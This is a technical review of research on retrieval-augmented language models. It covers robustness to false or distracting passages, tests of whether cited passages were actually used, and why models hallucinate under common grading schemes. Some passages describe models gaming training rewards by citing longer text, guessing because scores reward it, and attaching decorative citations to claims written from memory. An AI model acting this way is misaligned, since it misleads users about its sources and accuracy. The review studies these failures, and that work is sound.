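### Three measures of robustness

These experiments add chosen passages to the prompt. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, used whatever an ordinary search returned, with 11 models, five datasets, two retrievers and 5 to 100 passages per question. Let *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) be the score of a model's answer to question *q* with *k* passages in order *o*, and *f*(*q*, 0) the score of its closed-book answer. The three measures are:

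- No-degradation rate: the share of cases in which *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) ≥ *f*(*q*, 0).
- Retrieval size robustness: the share of cases in which the score with *k* passages is at least as high as with every smaller number of passages.
- Retrieval order robustness: the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score across different orders of the same passages.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly without passages, correctly with 5, incorrectly with 10 and correctly with 25. Its no-degradation rate on that question is 2/3. Its size robustness is 1/2, because the answer with 10 passages is worse than the one with 5, while the answer with 25 is as good as any before it.

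All 11 models scored above 75% on the geometric mean of the three measures, and GPT models scored highest. These results are much more encouraging than those from the experiments with false passages, probably because the searches covered fairly trustworthy collections such as Wikipedia and usually found the answer. The measures also reward consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that is always wrong gets a perfect score. Cao and colleagues therefore also report the geometric mean multiplied by average performance.

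They estimate that perfect robustness would add 8 points to GPT-5's performance and 15 to that of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, bringing their scores close together. These figures are upper limits, because the estimate keeps each model's best answer so far across passage counts and orders. Using the correct answers to pick the best of many attempts would raise any model's score.

The differences between model families depended a lot on the setup. Turning off reasoning hurt GPT and Qwen models more than the others, even on questions that a single passage can answer. Supplying the passages as search tool output, instead of pasting them into the prompt, helped Claude models. When the models could choose whether to search, GPT and Qwen became less robust. Claude and Gemini searched more than 99% of the time, Qwen3-4B 87% and GPT-5 33%. A ranking of families from one prompt format may therefore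 not hold in another. The order within a family can also change. GPT-5-mini was more robust than GPT-5 on one dataset of Bing queries.

### Family, size, training and date

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magic Mushroom*, controlled the passages more tightly. Each question came with ten passages, and the researchers varied how many were bad. Their names for the bad ones need translating:

| Name in *Magic Mushroom* | What it contains | Term used here |
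|---|---|---|
| Distracting | The correct passage with the key fact replaced by a false one | Polluted passage |
| Low quality | On-topic text with other errors, little information or broken formatting | Partly polluted |
| Inconsequential | Accurate on-topic text without the answer | Distracting passage |
| Irrelevant | Text from another question's pages | Random passage |

The next table gives scores out of 100 on the questions that need only one fact, with a mixture of all four types. GPT-4 graded the answers and gave partial credit. The last two columns give the percentage of questions that each model declined to answer.

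| Model | No passages | All good | Half bad | 90% bad | All bad | Declined, no passages | Declined, all bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.8 | 81.9 | 75.0 | 58.8 | 28.9 | 7.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.3 | 72.7 | 62.9 | 27.5 | 7.4 | 65.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 41.2 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 14.2 | 34.7 | 45.3 |
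| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.5 | 84.1 | 74.1 | 45.2 | 22.7 | 15.2 | 13.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 54.1 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 57.6 | 28.0 | 10.0 | 30.8 |

Model size matters more when the passages are bad than when they are good. The two Llama-3.1 models scored about the same with good passages, but the larger one was ahead by 14 points when 90% of the passages were bad. It was also ahead by 18 points with no passages, so its advantage may simply come from having learned more answers in training. Refusals are better evidence that larger models detect a problem with the passages. All three large models declined to answer more often with ten bad passages than with none, while all three small ones declined less often.

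Model family mainly affects how readily a model declines to answer. When given only bad passages, both Qwen models declined about 45% of the time, compared with 6% and 17% for the two Llama-3.1 models. Zhang and colleagues call Qwen conservative and Llama aggressive. At least for Qwen-2.5-7B, this has little to do with spotting bad evidence, since it declined even more often when it had no passages. Consistent with this, the five-model pollution experiment on long answers found only small differences between families in how much false passages harmed the answers.

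The R1-Distill models are Llama models trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. When given only bad passages, they declined to answer about twice as often as ordinary Llama models of the same size, but their scores differed by less than five points. Training on distracting passages can help more. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with highly distracting passages, and its accuracy on other questions from the same dataset rose from 12.8% to 32.0% when the prompt had no relevant passage. Training on ordinary search results raised it to 21.0%. But the model trained on hard distractors was slightly less accurate when a relevant passage was present (59.8% against 62.4%).

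No experiment here isolates the effect of a model's release date, because newer models also differ in size, data and training. The medical study's comparison of GPT-4o and Llama has the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues also report that scores collapse once more than half of the passages are bad. False passages cause much of this. Without them, scores fall steeply only when about 90% of the passages are bad. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a gradual decline. F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 0.548 to 0.442 as random replacements rose from 10% to 30% of the retrieved text. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result, because 30% is well below their threshold. Over the same range, F1 and the measure of how often retrieval found the right source both fell by about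 a fifth, which suggests that missing evidence caused most of the decline.

### Confidence, reasoning models and long prompts

A misled model that reports low confidence at least warns the reader. *NOVA* tested this by asking four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to state their confidence in each answer. Its main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. A model that reports 90% confidence every time and is right half the time has an error of 0.40.

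With ordinary search results, the models' average errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence only 55–57% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The two reasoning distillations among the four models were no better calibrated than the others.

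*NOVA* then gave two of the models the correct passage plus two bad ones. When the bad passages were false, stated confidence barely changed, but calibration error rose by about a third. Distracting and random passages raised confidence. Random text, which barely affects accuracy in the revised Power of Noise experiments, may therefore still do harm by making a model surer of answers it should doubt. This overconfidence may also explain why Joren and colleagues' method worked better with a separate check of whether the passages were sufficient than with the model's own confidence estimate alone.

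There is less evidence on reasoning models with very long prompts. *When Context Overwhelms* (2026) tested K2-Think-v2, a reasoning model that accepts a million tokens, with up to 100 documents, up to three quarters of them noise. On questions about conversations grounded in several documents, its hallucination rate ranged from roughly 20% to 33% and did not change consistently with the amount of noise. I wouldn't put much weight on these results, because no answer in the study matched its reference exactly and the best average F1 on one of the three datasets was 0.05. The scores were this low because the scoring expected short strings and the model wrote long answers. Cao and colleagues' results with up to 100 passages are more informative, and they show that extra passages usually didn't make short answers worse.

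### From short answers to long ones

Cao and colleagues included one set of questions with long answers, 200 customer-support requests to the website builder Wix. Robustness was much lower on this set. Size robustness was about 0.47, which they attribute partly to the natural variation in long outputs.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A short answer scores 0 or 1, so ties are common, and a tie counts as robust. A long answer gets a score on a fine scale, such as the share of reference facts it covers, and a tiny dip counts as a failure. Suppose that passages had no effect and every score were an independent random draw. On a scale without ties, the score at the *i*th of the six passage counts would be the best so far with probability 1/*i*, so size robustness would average

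(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) / 5 = 0.29

For right-or-wrong answers with 80% accuracy, the same assumption gives 0.81. The figure of 0.47 therefore can't show that extra passages harm long answers more than short ones.

The comparison with closed-book answers also transfers poorly from short questions to long answers, for a different reason. One good passage can be enough to answer a short question, but not to write a whole biography. In *Magic Mushroom*, every model in the table scored higher with one good passage among ten than with no passages. In the pollution experiment on long answers, every model scored lower with ten good passages among twenty than with no passages. The bad passages also differed, since all of those in the long-answer experiment contained errors.

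Abstention also has to work differently for long answers, because the retrieved passages may be sufficient for one claim and insufficient for the next. Joren and colleagues' method gives or withholds a whole answer. GPT-4's very short replies when its prompt contained only random documents show how little information a reader gets when a model declines outright. A version for long answers would have to judge whether the passages are sufficient for each claim and leave out only the claims for which they are not.

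The ranking of passages by harm is probably the finding that carries over best to long answers. In *Magic Mushroom*, false passages did the most damage and random ones the least, and the experiments on long answers suggest the same order. But the harm from a distracting passage may be harder to see in a long answer, because the passage can lead the model to pad the answer with true, correctly cited sentences, which factuality scores reward.

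## Tests of whether the model used the passage it cites

In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, 95.2% of the claims that GPT-4o cited to irrelevant passages were true. Some of those passages may have supported the claims despite counting as irrelevant. Alternatively, the model may have written claims from memory and attached the citations afterwards, which is called post-rationalization. To test for this, researchers change the passages and check whether the claim or its citation changes too.

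### Removing the cited passage

If a model took a sentence from a passage, deleting the passage should make the sentence less likely. A language model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. Researchers can therefore compare the sentence's probability under different prompts without generating a new answer. They use logarithms because the probabilities are tiny.

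Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score each source, usually a single sentence of a document, by how much it contributed to a statement *s*. To test the scores, they delete the *k* highest-scoring sources from the full context *C*:

top-*k* drop = log *p*(*s* | *C*) − log *p*(*s* | *C* without those *k* sources)

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, apply the same idea to the citations that a model writes itself. If *E* is the text that *s* cites, they calculate:

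- **Probability drop** = log *p*(*s* | *C*) − log *p*(*s* | *C* without *E*). A high value means the sentence needed the cited text.
- **Probability hold** = log *p*(*s* | *E*) − log *p*(*s* | *C*). A value near or above zero means the cited text was enough by itself.
- **Reward** = drop + hold = log *p*(*s* | *E*) − log *p*(*s* | *C* without *E*).

The question and the earlier part of the answer stay in the prompt throughout. In one invented case, an answer gives the opening year of an obscure footbridge and cites the only passage that mentions it. In another, the answer takes the year from passage 3 but cites passage 5, which is about the same bridge and gives no date.

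| | Used citation | Decorative citation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with all passages | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Without the cited passage | −12.0 | −4.2 |
| With the cited passage alone | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| Probability drop | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| Probability hold | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Reward | 7.0 | −1.8 |

Deleting the passage the model used makes the sentence about 3,000 times less likely (*e*⁸), while deleting the passage it cited but did not use makes the sentence only about 1.2 times less likely.

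A removal test can also identify a passage that the model misread, because deleting that passage makes the erroneous sentence less likely. A support check only shows that nothing backs the sentence.

Deleting sources one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. ContextCite deletes random subsets, about half of the sources each time, and records the statement's probability. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sources were present. Each source's weight in the linear model is its score, and a penalty pushes most weights to zero. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs with random subsets deleted were enough to trace the answer to two of the 98 sentences in the context. Across three datasets and two small models, ContextCite's scores from 32 such runs matched or beat scores based on the model's attention weights,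 on gradients or on similarity of meaning.

### Training a model on the removal test

Chuang and colleagues use the reward to improve citations without human labels. They start with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to cite individual sentences. For each statement in an answer, the model generates ten possible citations, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The researchers then train the model on pairs of answers with identical statements, so that it favors the version with the better citations. The training used only about 2,000 documents with questions.

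On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long documents, the original model had a citation F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 73.8. Choosing the best of ten raised it to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. Training barely changed the correctness of the answers. When Chuang and colleagues started from a model that had learned to cite from ContextCite's output instead of LongCite's labels, the score rose from 65.7 to 71.5.

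The model can also learn to cite more text instead of better text, since longer citations are more likely to include the relevant text. In the first version of the training, average citation length rose from 84 tokens to 153, and the score on one dataset fell below the untrained model's. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by padding the rejected citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished them from the preferred ones.

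The benchmark's judge, GPT-4o, grades whether the cited text supports each statement. The gains therefore show that citations with higher scores on the removal test also tend to support their statements better. The benchmark does not measure how many of the trained model's citations point to text it used.

### Planting the answer's words elsewhere

Wallat and colleagues tested whether copying a few words from an answer into another passage would make a model cite that passage. They put questions from real users to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They then copied a cited phrase from each answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and asked again. The phrase alone doesn't support any claim, so adding it should not affect the citations of a model that cites passages for their content.

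In 63–70% of cases the new answer repeated the original statement, which let them check its citation. The model then cited the altered passage:

- 12% of the time when it came from a random document
- 57% when it was one that the model had judged relevant but not cited
- 55% when the model had already cited it for something else

Wallat and colleagues' conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is too strong as an estimate for ordinary answers, because the planted phrase was there to attract citations. Answers that kept their original citation and added the altered passage also counted toward that figure. Cohere's prompt has the model write an answer without citations before it writes one with them, which may encourage it to match citations to the text after the fact.

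The experiment also didn't measure how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan added this control. In one example, they copied "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of the summary of the cartoon "Christmas with the Joker". The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon's summary, although the Heath Ledger article was still in the prompt.

This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set that uses web text. For passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, the rate was 79–90% when any citation of the altered passage counted, but the model also cited all of those passages without the planted words. The rate was 11–20% when only citations for the sentence that the planted words came from counted.

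Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Two showed no clear change in how faithfully they cited, and the third was three points worse on the web questions. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, and the agents could not run their own searches, so a smaller improvement is still possible.

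Some of the citations may have moved because the model was following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contains words from the answer after planting. They acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. Either way, the test shows that a citation can depend on matching words, but it is weaker evidence of where the model got the answer.

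### When the passage and memory agree

Suppose an answer gives 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened and cites a passage with that date. The model almost certainly learned the date in training, so deleting the passage barely lowers the probability of the sentence. The result would be the same for a decorative citation, yet the model may have read the date from the passage. Testing the model with only that passage doesn't help, because the sentence would be likely with any passage or none. Deletion can also fail when two passages contain the same fact, because the model can still get it from the other passage.

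Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test whether a model took a fact from the passages or from memory. They find a number or date that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. The model followed the passages if it repeats the false value, and relied on memory if it gives the original one. The table shows their results for questions with paragraph-length answers.

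| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, but Llama-3.1-8B relied on it more than a Qwen model almost twice its size. Models with 3B or more parameters added citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages. For example, when Abbas and colleagues changed the dates of the Seljuk Empire in the passages, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages.

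These rates are lower than Wallat and colleagues' partly because the tests detect different failures. If a model takes a date from one passage but cites another, the planting test may detect the mismatch, but the substitution test does not.

Small details of the method also affect the results. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to change the passages' titles, where models could still read the true value. Correcting this cut the measured rate of reliance on memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model relied on memory for 4.6% of claims when they moved dates by two to five years, and for 16.3% when they moved dates by more than a century. The test therefore partly measures whether a model rejects implausible dates, which is good judgment rather than bad citation. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the false value but objected to it. For example, it gave 2029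 as the year a television series ended and added that the dates in the passages looked wrong.

The deeper limitation is that the test shows which source the model follows when its memory and the passage conflict, but not which one it used when they agreed. A model's ability to answer from memory is weak evidence that it did. In Abbas and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-7B could state the original value without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

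They also used these results to test methods that need less computation. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Deleting one passage at a time averaged 0.61 across the six models, and ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. The best method, at 0.79, compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed number. It was still too weak to use, because most of the claims it flagged had come from the passages.

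An entailment model also did no better than guessing (0.51). This is at least partly a failure of the entailment model. Abbas and colleagues had removed the true value from every passage, so a careful check should have detected that the cited passage gave a different number. They explain the low score by arguing that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so a support check finds no mismatch. That is a good argument about ordinary answers, but it doesn't explain a result from passages that lacked the true value.

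### Evidence from real searches

Ordinary search results rarely contradict a model as clearly as an edited date does. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) studies how models respond to evidence as it appears on the web. Its dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with 5,490 pieces of evidence, most of them from Google and Bing searches. Two people labeled whether each piece was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim. About half had no clear stance or did not contain enough information to judge the claim.

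The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and the older Pythia-6.9B whether each claim was true, false or neither, with and without the evidence. They measured how much each model used the evidence with a score called ACU. For each of the three answers, they divided the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction. They counted the result as positive if the change fit the evidence and negative if it didn't, then averaged the three results.

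For example, refuting evidence might raise the model's probability for "false" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lower "true" from 0.5 to 0.2 and "neither" from 0.3 to 0.2. Dividing each change by the largest change possible in that direction gives 0.4/0.8, 0.3/0.5 and 0.1/0.3, so ACU is (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.33)/3 = 0.48. A negative score means the probabilities moved against the evidence.

Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with two synthetic datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA. On the synthetic datasets, Pythia and Llama responded much more strongly to supporting evidence than to refuting evidence, and often moved away from the latter. On DRUID, supporting evidence had less influence, and the models rarely moved away from the evidence. Llama followed the evidence more than Pythia on all three datasets.

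The difference is partly due to how the synthetic datasets were made. CounterFact fills short templates with false facts, and its evidence often repeats the claim word for word. Language models wrote ConflictQA's claims and much of its evidence, and earlier research had found that models rely more on text that matches what they already know. Both datasets also conflict with the model's memory more often than DRUID does. Llama's answer without evidence conflicted with 97% of CounterFact's supporting evidence and 71% of ConflictQA's refuting evidence, compared with 58% of DRUID's supporting evidence. Even 58% is probably high for everyday questions, because fact-checkers choose claims that people dispute.

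On DRUID, no single property of the evidence, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, was a good predictor of its use. Both models responded more to refuting evidence from fact-checking sites, perhaps because such pages address the claim directly. These correlations come from two small models choosing among three labels, so they may not hold for long answers. Still, they give reason to doubt that rates measured with edited passages, including those from Abbas and colleagues, would be the same with ordinary search results.

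### Signals inside the model

Some researchers look for traces of an answer's source in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies of this kind also relied on passages that contradict the model's memory, so they confused where an answer came from with how the model resolves such conflicts.

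van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, avoided such conflicts. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of Uganda, once with a document that names Kampala and once with an unrelated fact, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. They then copied activations from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured whether the model's next token was more likely to start a citation or end the sentence.

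Although the question has the same wording in both runs, copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model seems to mark a name it has already seen in the document. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less. Strengthening the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

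van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with answering and depends heavily on matching names. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than this suggests. They also studied one model, mostly with one document at a time.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four newer models (OLMo-3 and Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion parameters) where their answers came from. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether the document it is given states this or is about something else. It then attributes the answer to the document in the first case and to its own knowledge in the second.

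The researchers changed what the model had stored about the conversation after it answered but before they asked it about the source. Removing or replacing the document never changed the model's report. The report reversed every time they copied in the stored activations for the question and answer from a run with a different document but an identically worded question and answer. The models therefore base their reports on information stored while answering, rather than on rereading the document.

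Afendulev and colleagues caution that this trace may show only that a matching document was available, not that the model used it. All the models can name the capital of France without a document, so when one attributes "Paris" to the document, the experiment can't show whether that attribution is true.

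## Factual errors in answers written without documents

A model without documents has only its parametric knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that models often keep answering when that knowledge runs out. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

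The researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations and attribute them to the two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate a huge body of text in pretraining, and developers then turn it into an assistant in post-training.

### Why imitating text produces false statements

The argument about pretraining compares writing a response with an easier task, judging whether a finished response is valid. A language model assigns a probability to every response, so it can be used to sort a list in which half the responses are valid and half are false. A response is accepted as valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false responses to the question.

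The sorting can go wrong in two ways, and both lead to false statements when the model writes:

- **It accepts a false response.** The model gives that response a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it.
- **It rejects a valid response.** The model gives too little probability to something that its training text contains. The missing probability has to go elsewhere, and most of the alternatives are false.

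Adding up the two cases gives a lower limit on how often the model writes something false:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The 2 appears because each kind of mistake can affect only half of the list. |*V*| is the number of valid responses to a question. δ measures calibration as the gap between how often the training text and the model's own output contain responses above the threshold. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if the gap were large, scaling the probabilities of those responses up or down would fit the training text better.

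A question about someone's birthday, for example, has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones. If a model misclassified 10% of the list and δ were 0.02, it would give a false date at least about 17% of the time (0.20 − 2/364 − 0.02).

Sorting true birthdays from false ones is hard because no pattern connects a name with a date. A model can learn a birthday only by seeing it in training, and it may have seen it too rarely. Kalai and colleagues use an old estimate from statistics, in which the share of items in a sample that occur exactly once predicts how often the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

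That round figure holds only for very large training sets. The full theorem subtracts several terms, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration and a share of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

Other errors are unrelated to rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The researchers note that models receive text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. Retrieving documents would probably not have helped.

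False statements are still avoidable. A program with stored answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to any question they don't cover and never state a falsehood. But it would imitate its training text poorly, so its δ would be large. The theorem therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, and post-training could in principle teach them to stop making false statements.

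### When guessing beats abstaining

Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how the field grades models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than it gives for an acceptable answer that contains a falsehood.

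They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the expected score for answering. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

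| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one always guesses and the other abstains, the first gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average, while the second gets 60 right and none wrong. The guessing model scores higher on plain accuracy, 70 to 60, but lower if each wrong answer loses a point, 40 to 60.

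Scores for long answers can reward guessing too. In the F1@K formula that VeriScore uses, an answer with *S* supported claims out of *T* scores 2*S*/(*T* + *K*), as long as *S* is below *K*. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than *S*/(*T* + *K*), which is half the current score. For example, an answer with 6 supported and 2 unsupported claims scores 0.67 at *K* = 10, so adding a claim raises the expected score if that claim has more than a one-in-three chance of being supported. Training a model on this score would teach it to include claims that are more likely wrong than right.

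### How much the argument explains

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) first connected hallucination with facts seen once, but it treats a fact as whatever the training documents can contain. *Innovation* (2026) objects that a model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, whether or not it was true. In this report's terms, that is a failure of support rather than factuality. The 2025 paper is less open to this objection because it defines false responses separately. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, but the errors in real text would only add to a model's mistakes.

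A bigger problem with applying the theorem to the assistants people use is that its lower limit depends on good calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore can't predict how many false statements a finished assistant will make, although it explains why the pretrained model makes them.

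The claim about grading has a similar limit. The paper proves that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but it does not measure how much developers train toward those tests, or how much less models would guess if the scoring changed. The closed-book benchmarks show that models differ greatly in how often they guess, even though their developers face much the same leaderboards, so incentives from public tests can't be the whole explanation.

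The theory also fits short questions better than long answers. Under it, a biography with one false date and a biography with twenty each count as one error, though the researchers suggest that degrees of error would be more natural. A biographer can also leave out a doubtful date without writing "I don't know". The researchers mention omitting details as one way to handle uncertainty, but their scoring proposal does not cover it.

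### Knowing an answer and declining to guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, separates what a model knows from how often it guesses. Models answer questions on 41 topics without search, and each response counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Three figures come out of this:

- accuracy = correct / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + abstentions)
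- net score = (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it ignores the questions a model got right. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 10, has a hallucination rate of 50% (10 of 20). A model that answers 40 correctly and 18 incorrectly, and abstains on 42, has a rate of only 30% (18 of 60), even though it makes almost twice as many errors.

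*Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, lists the hallucination rates of five models at that time.

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 28% |

When DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to give a correct answer, it almost always gave a wrong one, while GLM-5.2 usually abstained. The post uses these numbers to argue against ever-larger models, but the five models come from four developers with different training methods, so size is only one of many differences between them. Even the two Claude models differ by 12 points, so the developer is only a rough guide to a model's result.

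Newer figures come from version 1.1 of the benchmark, so they are not directly comparable. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The article presents 4.2% as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates. If version 1.1 defines the rate as above, the 4.2% applies only to questions the model did not answer correctly, which were at most 55% of the total, so the true share is at most 2.3%. The model would then have abstained on up to about half of the questions, which is a real drawback for someone who wants an answer.

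Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Lucky guesses get full credit under this measure, so the ranking can't show which model makes fewer false statements.

A net score can hide the same difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on the public questions. That could mean anything from 57% correct and none incorrect to 78% correct and 21% incorrect. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. These roughly canceled out, leaving the net score slightly lower but within the margin of error. If the penalty for an incorrect answer had been 3 instead of 1, the net score would have been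 clearly lower than Mythos 5's.

Kalai and colleagues argued for changing the main leaderboards because separate hallucination tests would have little influence while the best-known scores rewarded guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's main Intelligence Index. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate would be expected if developers responded to such scoring, although Google may have had other reasons to train the model to abstain.

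### The same model with and without search

OpenAI has tested its models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The results below come from two accounts of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), gives average hallucination rates and says GPT-5.2's rate drops when it can browse the web. Aigazine gives lower figures, for answers with at least one major error and for single claims. These most likely come from the runs with browsing.

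| Model | Hallucination rate, no browsing | Answers with a major error, probably with browsing | Incorrect claims, probably with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

If this reading is right, and the first column also counts whole answers, search reduced the share of answers with errors by 57% for GPT-5, 31% for GPT-5.1 and 47% for GPT-5.2. These are large reductions, but even the best of the three models still made errors in roughly one answer in seventeen with search.

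A model that makes fewer mistakes from memory does not necessarily make fewer when it reads web pages. Each model did better than the one before when answering from memory, but GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures when browsing.

The share of answers with at least one wrong claim is six to seven times the share of claims that are wrong. If each flawed answer contained only one wrong claim, answers would average about seven claims. If answers are longer than that, errors must cluster in the same answers, as they did in the medical study by Kim and colleagues. An AI grader with web access judged the claims, so these rates depend on its searches.

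Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also tests models with search and from memory, but on different questions. Of its four tests, Search lets models use a search tool and Parametric does not. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on Search and 76.4% on Parametric, while GPT-5 scored 77.7% and 55.8%. GPT-5's 22-point gap does not measure the effect of search, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The comparison between the models is sounder, and it shows GPT-5 trailing by 21 points from memory but by only 6 with search, so search may partly make up for weaker recall.

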